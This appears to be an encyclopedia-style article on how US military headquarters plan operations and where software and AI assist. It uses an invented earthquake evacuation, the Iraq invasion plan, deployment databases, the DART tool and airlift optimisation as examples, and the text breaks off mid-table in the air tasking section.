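# Automation and AI in Military Operational Planning

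## How a headquarters plans a military operation

In military operational planning, a headquarters turns a political or military goal into a written plan or order that units can carry out. It specifies which forces go, where, in what sequence, with what supplies and under whose command. In the United States, a staff of officers and civilians prepares it for a commander using the seven-step joint planning process ("joint" means that more than one service takes part, such as the Army and the Navy). Staffs have used computers for decades to keep records and work out movement schedules. More recently, they have begun to try out AI for reading, drafting and weighing options, which people still do largely by hand. The work that software can usefully take over differs a good deal from step to step.

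### Levels, commands and staffs

Armed forces divide their activity into three levels. At the strategic level, national leaders choose goals and decide what they will risk and spend to reach them. At the tactical level, units fight battles or, in a relief mission, deliver aid. At the operational level, between the two, headquarters arrange many tactical actions, often over months and across a whole region, into campaigns and major operations that serve the strategic goal. Hurley and Greene (2025), in *Adopting a Data-Centric Mindset for Operational Planning*, call operational planning the connective tissue between strategy and tactics. They write that it supplies the "ways" by which a headquarters uses its forces and resources (the "means") to reach its objectives (the "ends"). The levels overlap in practice. Repairing a cracked runway is normally a job for an engineer platoon, but if it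 is the country's only runway, the defence secretary may follow the repair daily.

Combatant commands do much of the US planning at the operational level. A combatant command is a headquarters that commands forces from several services, either in one region (Central Command covers the Middle East) or for one function (Transportation Command moves people and cargo worldwide). It uses forces that the services recruit, train and equip. A combatant commander answers to the defence secretary and through the secretary to the president, so the command's work is also closely tied to strategy. For a particular operation, the commander often sets up a smaller joint task force, which does its own planning.

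A joint headquarters divides its staff into numbered sections. The intelligence section (J-2) describes the environment and any opponent. Hurley and Greene list what its officers typically gather for a plan: terrain, weather, light levels, estimates of what an enemy can and cannot do, and templates of how forces usually arrange themselves. The operations section (J-3) directs current operations and those in the coming days. The logistics section (J-4) covers supply, transport and maintenance, and the plans section (J-5) plans furthest ahead. Other sections handle personnel and communications. Lawyers, doctors and engineers also advise, and whether they belong to a numbered section depends on the headquarters.

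Each section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its own field. The logistics estimate might record how much fuel each base holds, how many trucks work, and whether supply could support a new operation next week. When a new task arrives, planners start from these estimates. If a section's estimate is out of date, the section spends the first hours rebuilding it.

No section can write a plan alone, so the headquarters forms an operational planning team. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes it as a temporary group drawn from operations, intelligence, logistics, communications and other fields to solve one planning problem. The team analyses the mission, develops and compares options, and recommends one to the commander. Its members usually keep their jobs in their home sections, and they go back to those sections for facts they do not have.

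### The seven steps of the joint planning process

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page describes joint doctrine as official advice that is always subordinate to the commander's judgement, so commanders shorten the seven steps, repeat them or run several at once. In an invented example, an earthquake has wrecked a coastal city in a friendly country. About 8,000 foreign civilians are stranded, the port is in ruins, and the airport has one damaged runway. The host government asks the United States to evacuate the civilians within ten days.

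Planning initiation, the first step, begins when a higher headquarters issues an instruction or when the commander anticipates a crisis and starts without one. The commander and a few senior planners work out how much time they have and whom they need on the team. They produce the commander's initial planning guidance and usually a warning order, a short notice to subordinate headquarters to start preparing. In the earthquake case, the guidance might be half a page requiring that everyone be evacuated within ten days, that the injured go first, and that no one land without the host government's consent. Subordinate units also need time to plan, so a common Army rule of thumb gives the headquarters one third of the available time and leaves them the other two thirds.

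Mission analysis comes second. The planning team reviews the guidance, the higher headquarters' order and the running estimates, and works out what the headquarters has to do. The order states some tasks explicitly ("evacuate 8,000 civilians"). The team has to infer others, such as finding these people, feeding them, checking their identities and obtaining permission to fly over neighbouring states. Planners also list the forces available, the limits on what they may do, the known facts and the assumptions. An assumption fills a gap that would otherwise stop the planning, for example that the damaged runway will continue to support medium transport aircraft. Somebody has to keep checking whether each assumption still holds.

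The main product of mission analysis is a mission statement, one or two sentences that give who, what, when, where and why. The team presents it in a briefing, along with updated estimates and a proposed list of the commander's critical information requirements. Hurley and Greene say the answer to each item on that list must bear on a decision that belongs to the commander, not the staff, and must be critical to the mission's success. For example, "Is the runway still open?" meets both requirements if a closure would force the commander to send ships. The Army's version of mission analysis has 18 substeps, and Hurley and Greene call it traditionally the most time-consuming and labour-intensive part of planning.

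In the third step, course of action development, the team works out different ways to carry out the mission. It starts from the approved mission statement, the commander's updated guidance and the list of available forces. Drawing on creativity research, Chapa and Cantu write that mission analysis calls mainly for divergent thinking, which opens up ideas, while this step requires the team to converge by grouping those ideas into coherent options. Army planners preparing for combat first compare the strength of the two sides, counting units and equipment and judging intangibles such as morale, and then lay out forces on a map. The team produces a sketch of each course of action and a short written statement of what each force does and when.

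Every option has to pass some basic tests. It must accomplish the mission, be possible with the forces and time at hand, carry an acceptable cost, differ genuinely from the other options and leave no major part of the job out. The earthquake team thinks of four. Evacuation by road fails at once, because the only highway crosses a collapsed bridge. Three options remain:

- Air only: twelve flights a day carry 90 people each, starting on day 2. That makes 1,080 people a day, so the last civilians leave on day 9.
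- Sea only: two ships sail on the morning of day 1, arrive four days later and take off 2,000 people a day by landing craft. They finish on day 8.
- Air and sea together: the aircraft start on day 2 with the injured, and the ships join on day 5. The last civilians leave on day 6.

The fourth step is analysis and war-gaming. War-gaming here mostly means that officers talk through an option turn by turn around a map, which requires no computer simulation. One officer states an action, another (often from the intelligence section) says how the opponent would react, and the first responds. A recorder notes what went wrong. In a relief mission, the second officer instead describes how the weather, crowds or another aftershock could affect the plan.

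Suppose the officer playing the earthquake closes the runway at the end of day 4. Under the air-only option, 3,240 people have left by then and 4,760 are still waiting. The commander sends for the ships, which sail on the morning of day 5, arrive on day 9 and can lift only 4,000 people before the deadline, so 760 miss it. To meet the deadline, the ships would have had to sail by the morning of day 4, while the runway still looked sound. The war game has shown that the commander must decide whether to send the ships before the runway closes, and planners look for decisions of this kind. The team finishes with refined courses of action, a list of decision points and a synchronisation matrix, which is a large table of who does what in each period.

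Comparison, the fifth step, sets the options against criteria that the staff should have chosen before the war game, so that nobody can pick them afterwards to suit a favourite. Each section judges the options from its own field. Logistics officers may say they can support only one of them comfortably, and the team leader has to fit these views together. The usual product is a decision matrix with a recommendation:

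| Criterion | Air only | Sea only | Air and sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| First civilians leave | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 2 |
| Last civilians leave | Day 9 | Day 8 | Day 6 |
| Runway closes after day 4 | 760 people miss the deadline | No effect | Finishes on day 7 |
| Ships needed from the start | None | Two | Two |

Staffs often convert such a table into weighted scores and add them up. The total can look more exact than it is, because the weights are matters of judgement. Whoever sets them has largely decided, for example, whether a three-day delay for the injured outweighs taking two ships from other tasks.

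At the sixth step, approval, the team briefs the commander, who chooses a course of action, modifies one, combines two or asks the staff for more work. This step produces a decision and a refined statement of the commander's intent. The defence secretary also reviews the decision for a combatant command's major plans. In the example, the commander chooses the combined option and tells the ships to sail that morning, before anyone has written the order.

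In the seventh step, the whole staff helps write either an operation plan, which is prepared for possible use, or an operation order, which directs forces to act. Planners write the main text, which covers the situation, the mission, how the forces will carry it out, supply, and command arrangements. The sections write annexes on their own fields, and movement specialists build a timed list of the units and cargo to move. A large plan can run to many hundreds of pages, and its parts have to agree. If the main text calls for twelve flights a day but the fuel annex is still based on an earlier draft with six, the evacuation stalls on its second day. The staff compares the documents to catch such mismatches before the commander signs. Subordinate headquarters then use the order as the input to their own first step.

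The Army uses a seven-step method called the Military Decision-Making Process. The steps are receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. Some names and products differ from those in the joint process, but an officer who knows one process can follow the other. Evidence from Army brigades is therefore relevant to joint headquarters too, although brigades plan for shorter periods and consult far fewer outside parties. Allied staffs use NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026).

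### Deliberate and crisis planning

The staff had only hours to plan for the earthquake, but most of a combatant command's large plans are prepared well in advance. *All According to Plan* (Hammond, Dean and Delts, 2025) distinguishes deliberate planning, also called contingency planning, from crisis planning. In deliberate planning, a staff prepares for something that may never happen, such as the invasion of an ally. It works through every step and bases the plan on assumptions about conditions years away. In crisis planning, the staff reacts to events. It works from current information, often settles quickly on one course of action, and issues orders within hours or days. If a plan for the situation already exists, the staff adapts it and breaks it down into orders for the units concerned.

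Hammond and colleagues estimate that developing a plan from start to finish takes around 24 to 36 months. They run a planning software project for the Army Corps of Engineers, so they have an interest in showing that the current process is slow, although Hammond also spent eight years in the Joint Staff's war plans division. Their main historical example also suggests that planning is slow. When Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks reviewed the Iraq invasion plan in November 2001, they found it largely unchanged from the one used in 1991, despite an update in 1998. Updating it again took another 16 months.

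Rumsfeld responded by trying to create "living plans", whose assumptions and data staffs would regularly check and update. According to Hammond and colleagues, this has not happened, and planning teams still give most of their time and attention to crises. In deliberate planning, the most useful tools show when an assumption has gone out of date, and planners have months to check what a machine has written. In a crisis, saving an hour may determine whether the ships sail in time, but the staff has little time to notice a mistake.

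### What software can do at each step

A decision-support system is software, with or without AI, that gathers data and produces information, drafts or options for the people making a decision. The term covers both a map that shows which roads are open and a program that ranks courses of action.

A large language model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that can read, summarise and write documents. It produces its answer piece by piece, using patterns learned in training and the material the user supplies. Its answers usually read well even where they are wrong.

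An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task in several steps using other software. An agent asked for an evacuation schedule might look up the available aircraft in a database, run a scheduling program, find too few crews, run the program again and write up the result.

These labels describe the technology and leave open how much of the work a staff hands over. For that it helps to distinguish five degrees of automation, here with examples from the evacuation:

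- Store: a database holds the list of aircraft, the state of the runway and each section's running estimate.
- Calculate: a program works out that twelve flights a day with 90 seats each need eight days to move 8,000 people.
- Draft: a language model writes a first version of the logistics annex from the course of action that the commander has approved.
- Propose: a program generates the air, sea and combined options, or recommends the combined one.
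- Act: when a sensor reports that the runway has closed, software sends the sailing order to the ships without waiting for a person to approve it.

The degree of automation should be assessed for each planning step rather than for a whole product, since the same system may store data during mission analysis and propose options during course of action development. A higher degree does not require more advanced technology, because a simple rule written decades ago can act by itself, while even the most capable language model may only produce drafts.

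The distinction between drafting and proposing is the hardest to maintain, because a tool meant only to put into words what people have already decided can also influence what they decide next. If a machine-written summary of the situation leaves out the cracks in the runway, the air-only option looks safer than it is, and the planning team may choose it even though no software recommended it.

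## Planning on slides, spreadsheets and email

A plan like the one in the earthquake example would be a folder of ordinary office files. The planning team briefs the commander from PowerPoint slides. It writes the order and most of the annexes in Word, and keeps its lists of units, passengers, fuel and food in Excel. Officers email these files to one another or save them on a shared drive, a disk that a whole section can open over the network. In January 2025 Hurley and Greene listed all of these tools, along with whiteboards, among those that staffs typically use when a new mission arrives.

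Slides suit a commander who will decide in the room, but subordinate headquarters that weren't there need full sentences specifying who does what and by when. A manual from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribes a format for joint orders, and the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026) now includes an example. Staff sections that have to calculate use spreadsheets. Staff therefore have to copy a single decision from one format to another. After the commander approves a slide, a planner rewrites it as a paragraph of the order, and a logistics officer types the dates from that paragraph into a table.

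Staffs above the combatant commands work in much the same way. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon, writes that the action officers who handle its daily business do essentially what their predecessors did in 1996 or 1956. They make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate with other offices. A job starts as a requirement, which may be a yearly routine or a half-formed spoken request. Someone assigns it to an office, where an action officer breaks the problem into parts and produces a paper, a course of action or a decision briefing. Someone then has to follow up until the job is finished.

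Canter once received a task to merge several streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date. The department's deputy had signed the memo assigning the task a few days before leaving office, and it listed no contact. The task was misassigned several times, sat for days at each office, and was weeks overdue when it reached Canter. Canter thinks software could have routed it better but would not have saved the project, which depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist and had no standing body to oversee it. This is one person's experience of Pentagon staff work, which is broader than campaign planning, but it is a reason not to blame every delay on file formats.

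### How a two-day delay spreads through the files

The same fact sits in many files, and people have to keep the copies consistent. Hammond and Delts write in *Army Corps of Engineers Research Supercharges Operational Planning* that changes do not reach the whole team automatically, so each member works from a different version. When several organisations plan together, it may be unclear whose version is correct.

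The earthquake plan is small enough that the copies can be counted. The commander has chosen to evacuate by air and sea together, and the ships have already sailed. Day 1 is 1 June. Under the original schedule, aircraft carry 1,080 people a day from 2 to 5 June, and the ships take 2,000 people on 5 June and the remaining 1,680 on 6 June.

Then the host government withholds permission to land until 4 June. Aircraft now fly from 4 to 6 June, the ships take 2,000 people on both 5 and 6 June, and the last 760 people leave by sea on 7 June. In this invented plan, the staff has to correct the following entries:

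| File | Entries to correct | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Main text of the order | First flight; last departure | 2 |
| Movement annex | Air passengers on 2, 3 and 6 June; sea passengers on 6 and 7 June | 5 |
| Fuel annex | Aircraft fuel for 2, 3 and 6 June; total fuel | 4 |
| Food annex | People staying in the camp on each night from 2 to 6 June | 5 |
| Medical annex | Departure of the first patients; their arrival at a hospital abroad | 2 |
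| Overflight annex | First and last day of the permits | 2 |
| Briefing slides | First flight, last flight and last departure on the timeline; first and last departure on the summary | 5 |

This one delay in a week-long operation requires 25 corrections in seven files. The staff cannot add two days to every date, because the first flight moves by two days, the last departure by one, and the ships' arrival not at all. Search-and-replace is also risky, because "5 June" is both the date of the last flight, which moves to 6 June, and the date the ships arrive, which does not change.

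Planners have long had a partial remedy in counting from a day they have not yet named. *Part A Mobilization Terms*, from Army course material, defines C-day as the unnamed day on which a deployment begins. A plan can schedule the first flight for the day after C-day, and if the whole operation is delayed, the staff changes the date of C-day and leaves the annexes alone. The method fails when only part of the operation is delayed, as here, because the gap between the ships and the aircraft has changed.

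If the staff makes each correction properly 98 times out of 100, and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all 25 right is 0.98 to the power of 25, or about 60 per cent. About four times in ten, at least one old figure remains. It may be a harmless one, such as a wrong date on a summary slide, but it may also be in the food annex. The original figures there add up to 19,200 overnight rations from 2 June onwards, and the delay raises the need to 27,520. If nobody corrects that annex, the camp has 3,200 rations left for 6,920 people on the night of 4 June. Nothing in the file would show the reader that the figure is wrong, because an outdated number looks the same as a current one.

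Emailing the files makes this worse, because every attachment is a new copy. If the staff had already sent the seven files to three subordinate headquarters, 21 outdated copies would be in circulation. Each headquarters would have to notice the replacements and redo any work based on the old files.

Since 2010, Microsoft Office has let several people edit one file in near real time. Hammond and Delts report that military planners have made limited use of this feature, partly because it needs the right licences and credentials and partly out of habit. Experienced planners interviewed by their team complained of higher travel costs, version conflicts, plans that were hard to update quickly and, above all, wasted time. The article does not give the number of interviews, and Hammond and Delts are building a replacement for these tools, but the complaints fit the mechanism.

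Co-editing would also have solved only part of the problem in the example. It prevents conflicting copies of one file, but the movement annex and the food annex are separate files, and somebody typed the same passenger numbers into both. Office can link a table in one file to a table in another, but the link depends on the path to the original file and usually breaks once an officer emails the document to a headquarters that cannot open that path.

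Even before anyone writes the plan, planners copy figures on troops, supplies or weather from other systems, reformat them and paste them into their own files, where the figures go out of date. Hurley and Greene object mainly that commanders end up making decisions with stale information. Secrecy is another barrier, because the department runs separate networks for different levels of classification. Canter notes that classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. A change on one network therefore does not automatically appear on another.

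Real plans are far larger than seven files. Chris Miller, a former acting defence secretary, told Forbes in January 2025 that commanders had for years built complex plans on hundreds and sometimes thousands of slides. If an official ordered a change, teams could spend weeks updating the slides by hand. Miller was then joining the board of Onebrief, which sells software to replace such slides. Forbes published his remarks in *Investitor ulaže u startup za planiranje ratova*, a report on the company's latest funding.

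### The Iraq plan, OPLAN 1003

People who want better planning software often cite the US plan for invading Iraq, Operation Plan (OPLAN) 1003. *Adaptive Planning* (Klein, 2007) gives a fuller account. On 26 November 2001 Rumsfeld flew to Tampa, Florida, to see Franks, who headed Central Command. Franks outlined a plan that was still largely the 1991 one, with a slow build-up of supplies and an invasion force of 500,000. It had been approved in 1996, and its assumptions no longer matched current intelligence, but it was the only plan available if the president decided to go to war at once. On 4 December Rumsfeld asked for alternatives. He wanted to know how quickly enough forces could arrive and what would change if the president accepted more risk.

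The Hoover Institution also puts the plan at half a million troops, with more than half a year of preparation, but *Top Secret Polo Step* (Battle and Blanton, 2007) gives a force of more than 380,000. Either way, the plan was far bigger and slower than Rumsfeld wanted.

It is less clear that office files were to blame for the 16 months it took to update and execute OPLAN 1003. Hammond and colleagues say that plans at the time were a disorganised collection of Office and PDF documents, and that the slow transfer of information from these files into tactical systems was a major reason for the delay. They draw the story from Klein, who was a war planner on the Joint Staff, but Klein does not mention office files. His article blames outdated assumptions, a 24-month planning cycle, and civilian leaders who saw a plan only when it was finished. It also describes headquarters that planned one after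 another and had to bring their planners together in one place. Klein does complain that planners had few tools for working in parallel online with access to key data, which is the closest he comes to the software argument.

The 16 months are also roughly the time between the Tampa meeting and the invasion on 20 March 2003, and rewriting the plan took only part of that time. According to the chronology in Battle and Blanton, Franks briefed President George W. Bush on a revised concept with 275,000 troops on 28 December 2001, about a month after the review. Most of the following year went on arguments about the size of the force and how much warning it would need. Central Command drafted one version that assembled the force before attacking, another that began with air strikes while troops were still arriving, and a hybrid of the two. Diplomacy at the United Nations then gave the military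 several more months to prepare. Linked files might have made each new version quicker to produce, but they would not have resolved the disagreement over how many troops to send.

The case is better evidence of how a plan goes out of date when nobody maintains it. Under the "living plans" reform that followed, staffs were supposed to review the highest-priority plans at least every six months, with alerts when live data showed that an important condition had changed. Plans stored as documents cannot trigger such alerts, so somebody has to remember to open the file and check each assumption against current conditions.

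### Complaints about slides in Iraq and Afghanistan

The slides from 2002 also became notorious as a substitute for a written order. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the allied ground forces in the invasion, wanted Franks to give him an explicit order on how to fight the war and why. Franks instead passed on slides already shown to Rumsfeld, so McKiernan had to plan before the headquarters above him had written its order. McKiernan later told the journalist Thomas Ricks, in remarks that Battle and Blanton reproduce, that "nobody wants to plan against PowerPoint slides." Andrew Bacevich, a retired Army colonel, called it reckless to imagine that slides could replace the usual methods of preparing a war.

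By 2010 the complaints had spread well beyond that episode, and the New York Times article *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is PowerPoint* (Bumiller, 2010) collected many of them. General James Mattis of the Marine Corps said that PowerPoint "makes us stupid". Brigadier General H.R. McMaster had banned slide presentations when he led the operation to secure the Iraqi city of Tal Afar in 2005. He objected most to bullet points, such as lists of a conflict's causes, because they leave out how political, economic and ethnic forces interact. He said slides can create an illusion of understanding and control.

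Thomas Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, had attacked the same habit the year before in his article "Dumb-Dumb Bullets". His example was the bullet "accelerate the introduction of new weapons", which does not say who should do it. In an order, that omission would be a serious fault, because a task assigned to nobody does not get done. On a slide it is easy to miss, because the briefer can say who is responsible, but people who receive only the file never hear the explanation.

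Officers also complained about the time slides took. Lieutenant Sam Nuxoll, a platoon leader in Iraq, said making them took up most of the working day, because nearly every event called for a storyboard with photographs, diagrams and text. Captain Crispin Burke, an operations officer at Fort Drum in New York State, said they took an hour a day. Both served at the tactical level, and neither figure measures how much time planning staffs in a large headquarters spend on slides.

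It is harder to establish whether slides led to worse decisions. In the August 2002 briefings, planners assumed that a credible provisional government would be in place by the day of the invasion. They also projected that only 5,000 US troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006. Blanton later called the plan's assumptions delusions. But a well-written paper can contain false assumptions too, and Bumiller found nobody who blamed PowerPoint for mistakes in the two wars. A more plausible harm is that bullet points let planners leave out their reasons, which gives a sceptical reader less to argue with.

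### What documents do well

Many of the officers who complained about slides kept using them. Mattis used them in a third of his briefings. General Stanley McChrystal, who led the American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, sat through two slide briefings a day and three more each week. General David Petraeus found some slide briefings agonising but liked slides for showing maps and statistical trends. Even Hammes, in a passage that DaniWeb quotes, conceded that slides can be very effective for simply conveying information. When a commander makes decisions in briefings, the staff has to produce something for them, whatever software holds the plan.

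Some of the bad effects also come from how people run the meeting. Defense Secretary Robert Gates insisted on getting the slides the night before so he could read them and shorten the briefing.

The case for written text is stronger. Commanders told Bumiller that a five-page paper can hold more information than a set of slides, and that slides spare the briefer the work of polishing an argument. That work is part of planning, because an officer who has to write "the engineer company repairs the runway by 3 June so that flights can begin on 4 June" has to find out which company, whether it has the materials, and whether the two dates fit together. Canter argues that a staff that hands over too much of its analysis to AI can no longer explain how it reached its conclusions. Planners come to understand their own plan during some of the hours that automation might save.

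Ordinary files are also robust. They open on almost any computer, including one on an isolated network, and a local copy still works if the connection to a server fails. An officer can print them or give them to an ally who does not have the same planning system. When a commander signs a finished document, anyone can later check what was approved. If the plan updates itself from live data, the staff has to save a fixed version to make that check possible.

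A fixed, dated document also keeps a record of what officers advised at the time, even if their assessments change a week later. In August 2026, The New Republic's *Pentagon Erupts Over Report on Classified Warnings Against Iran War* described senior officers' warnings against prolonging the war with Iran. The warnings had appeared in the 14 August edition of the Secretary of Defense Orders Book, a classified document on the availability and readiness of US forces.

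The Iraq slides survived in the same way. Joyce Battle of the National Security Archive, a private research organisation, asked the Army in 2004 for records of the debates over troop numbers, and Central Command released the slides in January 2007. They are a poor record. One slide has no label, the archive's list gives no date for eight of the twelve sections, and the archive had to add a glossary because outsiders could not follow the abbreviations. The slides also leave out what the briefers said while presenting them.

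### How common the practice still is

Recent writers agree that the method is still in use. Hammond and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that plans are still kept in Office and PDF documents and that no planning tool is yet in wide use. *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major* (2025), an essay for Army staff officers published by From the Green Notebook, asks why there are still so many slides. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at where AI could support military decisions, including planning daily air missions. It found that much of the necessary data exists only at individual units, often in slides or in spreadsheets that each unit designed for itself.

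Most of the sharpest criticism comes from people who are offering an alternative, such as Hammond's team and Miller. Hurley and Greene work for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with a large defence business. Canter's account matters more because it comes from inside the Pentagon and promotes no product, although it covers staff work in general.

None of these sources reports how many headquarters or plans still depend on office files. The practice is not universal. Axios' *Onebrief, now valued at $2 billion, acquires Battle Road* (2026) reported in January that Onebrief was working with most US combatant commands. "Working with" could mean that one team is trying the software or that a whole staff writes its plans in it, and a command that has bought it may still brief from slides and email the finished order as a document.

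## Computer scheduling of deployments and air missions

Planners write US plans in office files, but they have long used a database to list the people and cargo that must move. Scheduling is largely arithmetic on weights, distances and dates, so staffs gave it to computers long before anyone tried to draft plans with AI. Air planning is only partly computerised, with software writing out the final order while planners still do much of the earlier work in spreadsheets and slides.

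### Deployment lists and the systems that hold them

Planners call the list time-phased force and deployment data, or TPFDD. "Time-phased" means it sets out who arrives when. According to its entry in Sõnaveeb, an Estonian dictionary portal, the list records units already in place, units that will deploy, the order in which they should reach the port of arrival, and their routes. It also estimates the cargo and people that don't belong to a particular unit, and how much of the shared transport fleet the whole movement will need.

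In the earthquake plan, one line might describe a water-supply platoon with 40 people and 60 tonnes of equipment, ready to leave its base on day 1, travelling by air through a named airport and due by day 3. In practice, a medium-sized list has about 7,000 movement requirements and a large one has 40,000, according to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992).

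The US military stores these lists mainly in the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES). The Pentagon has been trying to replace it with the web-based Joint Planning and Execution System (JPES), which runs on a secret network. *Joint Planning and Execution System (JPES)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), describes software that planners use to create, edit, schedule, store and search deployment data.

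Replacing the JOPES data store has taken years, although storing data is the lowest degree of automation. In its previous annual report, DOT&E had expected JPES to take over in fiscal 2024. Delays then pushed the main operational test to fiscal 2026, and nobody had yet tested the system's resistance to cyberattack. JOPES was to stay in service until every user had JPES. A course list from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) still included demonstrations of the JOPES editing tool, and DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no separate entry on JPES.

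### DART, the replanning tool of 1990–91

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving forces to Saudi Arabia in Operation Desert Shield. Transportation Command had to keep revising the deployment list, and the existing systems made this slow and awkward. Berliner and colleagues write that creating or changing a list often took longer than the crisis it was for. Days could pass between simulating the transport and changing the plan based on the results.

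DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, already had an experimental planning project. In autumn 1990 the project's developers turned part of it into a working tool, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). Transportation Command and European Command used DART that winter.

A planner using DART loaded a list and selected lines by almost any feature, such as everything due to pass through one port, or used ready-made searches to find common errors. A single command could then change all the selected lines. Next, the planner specified the number and types of aircraft and ships, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. A simulation applied that transport to the list and graphed arrivals and the load on each port. If too much arrived late, the planner changed the list and ran the simulation again.

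DART's main contribution was to shorten this loop, from days to minutes according to Berliner and colleagues. Their more modest design targets called for a staff to be able to edit a 7,000-line list covering 30 days within six hours, and to analyse three courses of action within two hours. These targets are not trial results. All three writers worked for organisations that took part in the project.

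DART performed calculations but did not propose a plan. Its developers intended to add a function that would build a full list from a short description of the major forces, but they had not integrated it by December 1992. Berliner and colleagues thought the main limit on analysis had become the planners' ability to use the new tools. They also expected that easier access to the data might create a need for better data.

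The best-known claim about DART is that it repaid DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months, which Hedberg (2002) attributes to the agency's director, Victor Reis. Reis ran the agency that had paid for DART, and checking his claim would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without it. It is also doubtful how much of the gain came from AI. Berliner and colleagues credit "intelligent systems technologies", but their list of DART's major benefits consists of faster workstations, an architecture open to other programs, a graphical interface, a set of integrated planning functions and a modern database.

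*Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes how Transportation Command put data specialists on its operations floor during the US war with Iran. In two weeks, the specialists built about 33 small applications within the Maven Smart System, a data platform that US commands share. One tool could give the commander a summary of the past day's movements, including how many were late, in about 15 seconds. That task had taken four or five people several hours. The figures come from the command's own chief data and AI officer and do not measure accuracy.

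### Allocation as an optimisation problem

With DART, people made the schedule and the computer tested it. An optimisation program finds the schedule itself, provided someone has stated the problem in numbers. Suppose there are several loads, numbered *i*, and several aircraft, numbered *j*. Each possible pairing has a cost cᵢⱼ, such as the fuel that aircraft *j* burns to deliver load *i*. The unknowns are yes-or-no variables: xᵢⱼ is 1 if aircraft *j* takes load *i*, and 0 if it does not. The program looks for the values that

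minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

while respecting three limits:

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every load, so that exactly one aircraft takes it.
- wᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Kⱼ for every pairing, so that no load weighs more (wᵢ) than its aircraft can lift (Kⱼ).
- Σᵢ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Tⱼ for every aircraft, so that the hours its flights take (tᵢⱼ) fit into the hours its crew may work (Tⱼ).

In an invented case from the relief operation, three loads are at different bases, so each needs its own flight. There are three aircraft, and each crew may work 12 hours. The table gives the fuel and time for every pairing of load and aircraft, with the load's weight and the aircraft's lifting capacity in brackets.

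| Load | Aircraft A (20 t) | Aircraft B (18 t) | Aircraft C (12 t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field hospital (16 t) | 30 t of fuel, 7 hours | 38 t of fuel, 7 hours | Too heavy |
| Runway repair kit (10 t) | 18 t of fuel, 6 hours | 22 t of fuel, 6 hours | 27 t of fuel, 8 hours |
| Water plant (6 t) | 16 t of fuel, 6 hours | 17 t of fuel, 5 hours | 12 t of fuel, 5 hours |

Three loads can be assigned to three aircraft in 27 ways, eight of which stay within every limit. Of those eight, the one that uses the least fuel puts the hospital on A, the repair kit on B and the water plant on C, for 30 + 22 + 12 = 64 tonnes. A planner who started with the repair kit might have put it on A, where it needs four tonnes less. But carrying both the hospital and the kit would take A's crew 13 hours, which is over their limit, so the hospital would have to go on B, where it needs eight tonnes more. The total would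 then be 68 tonnes.

Now aircraft A breaks down before anything has left. The hospital is too heavy for C, so it must go on B. B then has five hours left, too few for the repair kit, so the kit must go on C. C then has four hours left, too few for the water plant, so the plant must go on B's second flight. This is the only assignment that still works, and it burns 38 + 27 + 17 = 82 tonnes of fuel. All three loads have changed aircraft, although only the hospital was due to fly on A.

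If the breakdown happens after ground crews have loaded the water plant onto C, and the plant has to stay there, no solution exists, because moving the repair kit would take a thirteenth hour from the crew of either B or C. A program can report that one more hour on B would solve the problem with 72 tonnes of fuel. A person has to decide whether it is safe for a tired crew to fly that hour.

In a real operation, each move also changes a landing slot, a fuel delivery and perhaps an overflight permit, and the same aircraft have other work the next day. The number of combinations grows very quickly. There are 20⁴⁰, or about 10⁵², ways to assign 40 loads to 20 aircraft.

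To avoid trying every possible plan, programs commonly start by solving an easier problem in which loads may be split into fractions. This gives a total that no real plan can beat. The program then fixes the yes-or-no choices one at a time and discards any branch whose best possible total is worse than that of a complete plan it has already found.

Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport aircraft, has bought software of this kind. Breaking Defense's *Air Mobility Command tries AI to speed up airlift planning* (2024) describes ARTIV, which DEFCON AI delivered in summer 2024. The software first uses conventional mathematical optimisation to choose aircraft, crews, routes and bases. A second part uses game theory and intelligence data to estimate how an adversary might disrupt the operation, and recommends backups. The user can favour low cost, speed or resilience with a slider,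 and more resilience means more spare aircraft and crews.

Paul Selva, a retired general who co-founded the company, told Breaking Defense that a run takes five to ten minutes, while planners need days to do the calculation properly, or hours if they are very fast. This is a vendor's comparison, and it covers only the calculation, not all of planning. ARTIV then handled only airlift. Adding trucks, trains and ships required much more computation, and the engineers had not yet worked out how to keep a run under ten minutes.

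### The air tasking cycle

Combat aircraft need a more complicated schedule than cargo because one mission may depend on several others. An air operations centre, the headquarters that plans and directs air missions for a region, produces this schedule as a daily air tasking order. The order covers 24 hours of flying and lists each mission's aircraft, call signs, times, radio frequencies and refuelling arrangements.

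CSET's *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of how air operations centres produce the air tasking order. It covers air battle management, which is narrower than campaign planning at a combatant command but unusually well documented. Producing an order nominally takes 72 hours. Because a new order is due every day, a centre normally has about three future orders in preparation while it carries out the current one.

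| Stage | Hours before flying begins | Main product | Main tools | Role proposed for new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Air operations directive | Staff work | Outside the proposal |
| Target development and nomination | 60–36 | Prioritised target list | Spreadsheets and slides | Keep one shared, current set of data |
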